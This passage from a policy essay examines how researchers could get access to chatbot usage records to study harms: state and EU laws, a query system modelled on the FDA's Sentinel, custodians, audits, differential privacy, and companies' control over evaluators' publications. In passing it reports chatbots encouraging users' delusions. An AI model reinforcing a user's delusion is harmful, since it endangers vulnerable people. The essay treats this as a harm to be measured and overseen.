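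California's frontier AI law is narrower, mainly covering catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It probably would not have covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia or the break-in at the Australian Medicare site. The state's companion chatbot law will produce a count of how often chatbots referred users to crisis services, but no information about what happened to those users.

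Other states may go further. Sixteen had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The report suggests that Virginia require companies to report adverse incidents, including bad responses to people in crisis, and that the state's mental health department collect data from local mental health agencies on crises associated with digital products. The second idea is more promising because the data would come from people who treat patients. The commission acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to enforce such a law.

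Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a legal right to see usage records. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to mental well-being. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible, which is of little help in studying private conversations.

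The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, so researchers can't yet use the law to get ChatGPT's records. How much they will get once it applies is unclear, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million users of web search in the EU, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But Nicholas noted that if a chatbot conversation counts as private messaging, Article 40 would exclude it. Whether researchers can use these records to study delusions depends almost entirely on how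 regulators classify the conversations.

Social media companies' record under the same law is not encouraging. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) examined platforms' policies up to the end of 2024. X had closed its program for academics in 2023 and charged up to $5,000 a month for data. It announced a replacement in January 2024 but had given no details by December. Access may have improved since then. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is now using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

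Privacy laws in the EU and California let users obtain a copy of their own data, which they can give to researchers. A patient could therefore share a chat history with researchers even if the developer refused to cooperate with their study. The copy may leave out important context, such as the model version.

In the United States, the FTC can demand documents when it investigates possible harm to consumers. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands were more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Neither account mentions usage logs. The FTC could ask for those too, but it generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so researchers could not use them.

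### A Sentinel-like system for AI

Through its Sentinel system, the FDA sends questions to insurers and receives only totals. A similar system for AI would first need a common record format. For each conversation, the developer would store the date, the exact model version, the length of the conversation, the user's approximate age and a code in place of the user's name. A shared program would add labels, such as whether the user expressed a delusion and whether the chatbot encouraged it. Researchers could test that program on public conversations, where they can check the labels by reading the text.

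An independent center would then write a query and send it to every developer. Suppose it asked how many people had used each version of a chatbot for at least a month, and how many of them had a delusion that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged. If the answers were 300 of 2 million users for the old version and 450 of 1.5 million for the new one, the rates would be 15 and 30 per 100,000. The center would learn that the problem was twice as common among users of the new version, without seeing any of their conversations.

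These records would measure exposure better than Sentinel's, because a developer knows exactly what the chatbot told the user and when. An insurer knows that a patient collected a drug but not whether she took it.

But Sentinel uses records from insurers, which don't make the drugs, and those records show who later became ill. AI developers hold the records of their own products, and chat logs contain no later diagnoses. The result in the example is therefore a relative risk of alarming conversations, not of illness. If the new version were better at challenging delusions, some users might abandon it, and the number of alarming conversations would fall even if those users became no healthier. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, gone into hospital or died. Sentinel can distinguish some of these cases because insurers record when each person was enrolled.

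The system would also miss many users. Developers agree not to keep some business customers' conversations. Stein and colleagues add that people can run openly available models on their own computers, which leaves no central log.

### Custodians, audits and consent

One remedy for the conflict of interest is an outside custodian, which would hold a copy of the records and run the queries itself. The developer could not refuse an awkward query or alter the results. But the developer would still supply the copy, so someone would have to check that it was complete.

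Auditors could check whether the custodian had the conversations that users had donated. If a developer left out 1% of conversations at random, a check of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it. But if it left out only the most damaging one in 10,000, the same check would have about a 10% chance of finding a gap. So auditors should also open test accounts and hold conversations that ought to receive a warning label. If only 160 of 200 such conversations appeared in the totals, the system would be missing about a fifth of such conversations.

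Using test accounts might break the developers' rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of five AI companies and found that researchers often have to guess what the terms allow. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect public-interest research from lawsuits, and audits would need that protection.

To get the missing diagnoses, which neither a custodian nor an audit would provide, researchers would have to link chat records to medical records with users' consent. If 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU agreed, the study would have about 1.6 million people. At a rate of 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, about 480 of them would have a first episode each year, enough to compare heavy users with light users. Volunteers would differ from other users, but this would distort a comparison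 among them less than an estimate for all users. The main obstacle in Europe is access to the medical records, since most of the EU's new rules on research access don't apply until 2029.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and few expect a researcher to read those messages. Removing names is not enough, because the details of someone's life can identify them. If users believed outsiders might see their messages, some would stop asking for help. A custodian would also create a second copy that hackers could steal or the police could demand.

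This argument is strong against handing over raw conversations without consent, but weaker against a system that returns only counts. Counts can still reveal private information, though. Someone could ask how many users in a small town had discussed suicide, then ask again excluding people aged 43. If the answer fell from 12 to 11 and the town had only one user of that age, the person asking would learn that this user had discussed suicide.

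*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that one person's data makes almost no detectable difference to it. Noise that typically changes a count by 10 hardly affects a total of 70,000 but makes a total of 24 nearly useless. For rare harms, it would be better to combine all the developers' counts securely and add noise once, to the total.

Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers donated the political ads they saw, partly on the grounds that its privacy settlement with the FTC required it to. Nicholas recounts that the FTC disagreed and said Facebook had used the settlement as "a pretext to advance other aims".

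Developers also have good reason to protect chat logs as trade secrets, since a competitor can use them to train a rival model. Nicholas describes how researchers used 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations to build a model that cost $300 to train and had about 90% of the performance of one of OpenAI's models. Nobody could train a rival model on a table of usage counts. Figures on use by industry might still help a competitor find customers, but a regulator could delay publishing them. Stein and colleagues argue that some disclosure may even improve competition, and warn that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. A company may also fear that researchers will damage its reputation by finding harm, but that is what the research is meant to do.

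The cost depends on how many conversations are labeled. At a tenth of a cent each, labeling a random sample of a million would cost $1,000. Following a million people who each had 20 conversations a month would cost $240,000 a year. Staff, audits and legal work would probably cost far more, but Sentinel costs about $21 million a year at most. Small developers could be exempt, just as the Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from its strictest rules.

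Who pays for monitoring may matter more than how much they pay. Stein and colleagues caution that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that when Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Australia's joint registry offers a model, since device suppliers pay for it through a government levy but don't control the data.

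### Who decides what outsiders may publish

Access is of limited use if the company can block publication of the findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But in private negotiations both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the talks.

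The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. These precautions seem reasonable. Company control over the final report is harder to justify, because information a company considers secret may also be what readers need to judge the risk. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

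Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on October 5, the sources said, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but that new firms needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports, and said it normally removes confidential details but lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

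The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it had a veto over some reports. Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR had worked with Anthropic before, so the announcement does not show what an evaluator new to Anthropic could publish.

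These evaluators study models and safety practices, not injuries to users, but researchers who want usage data will face the same negotiation. Burnat and Davidson rate compulsory review before publication as worse than offering no access, giving platforms −25 points for the first and zero for the second. That seems too harsh, since a short review could catch a breach of privacy. Nicholas's more practical proposal would let companies set privacy and security conditions, but neutral outsiders would help decide which projects to approve, and no company would have the final say on publication.
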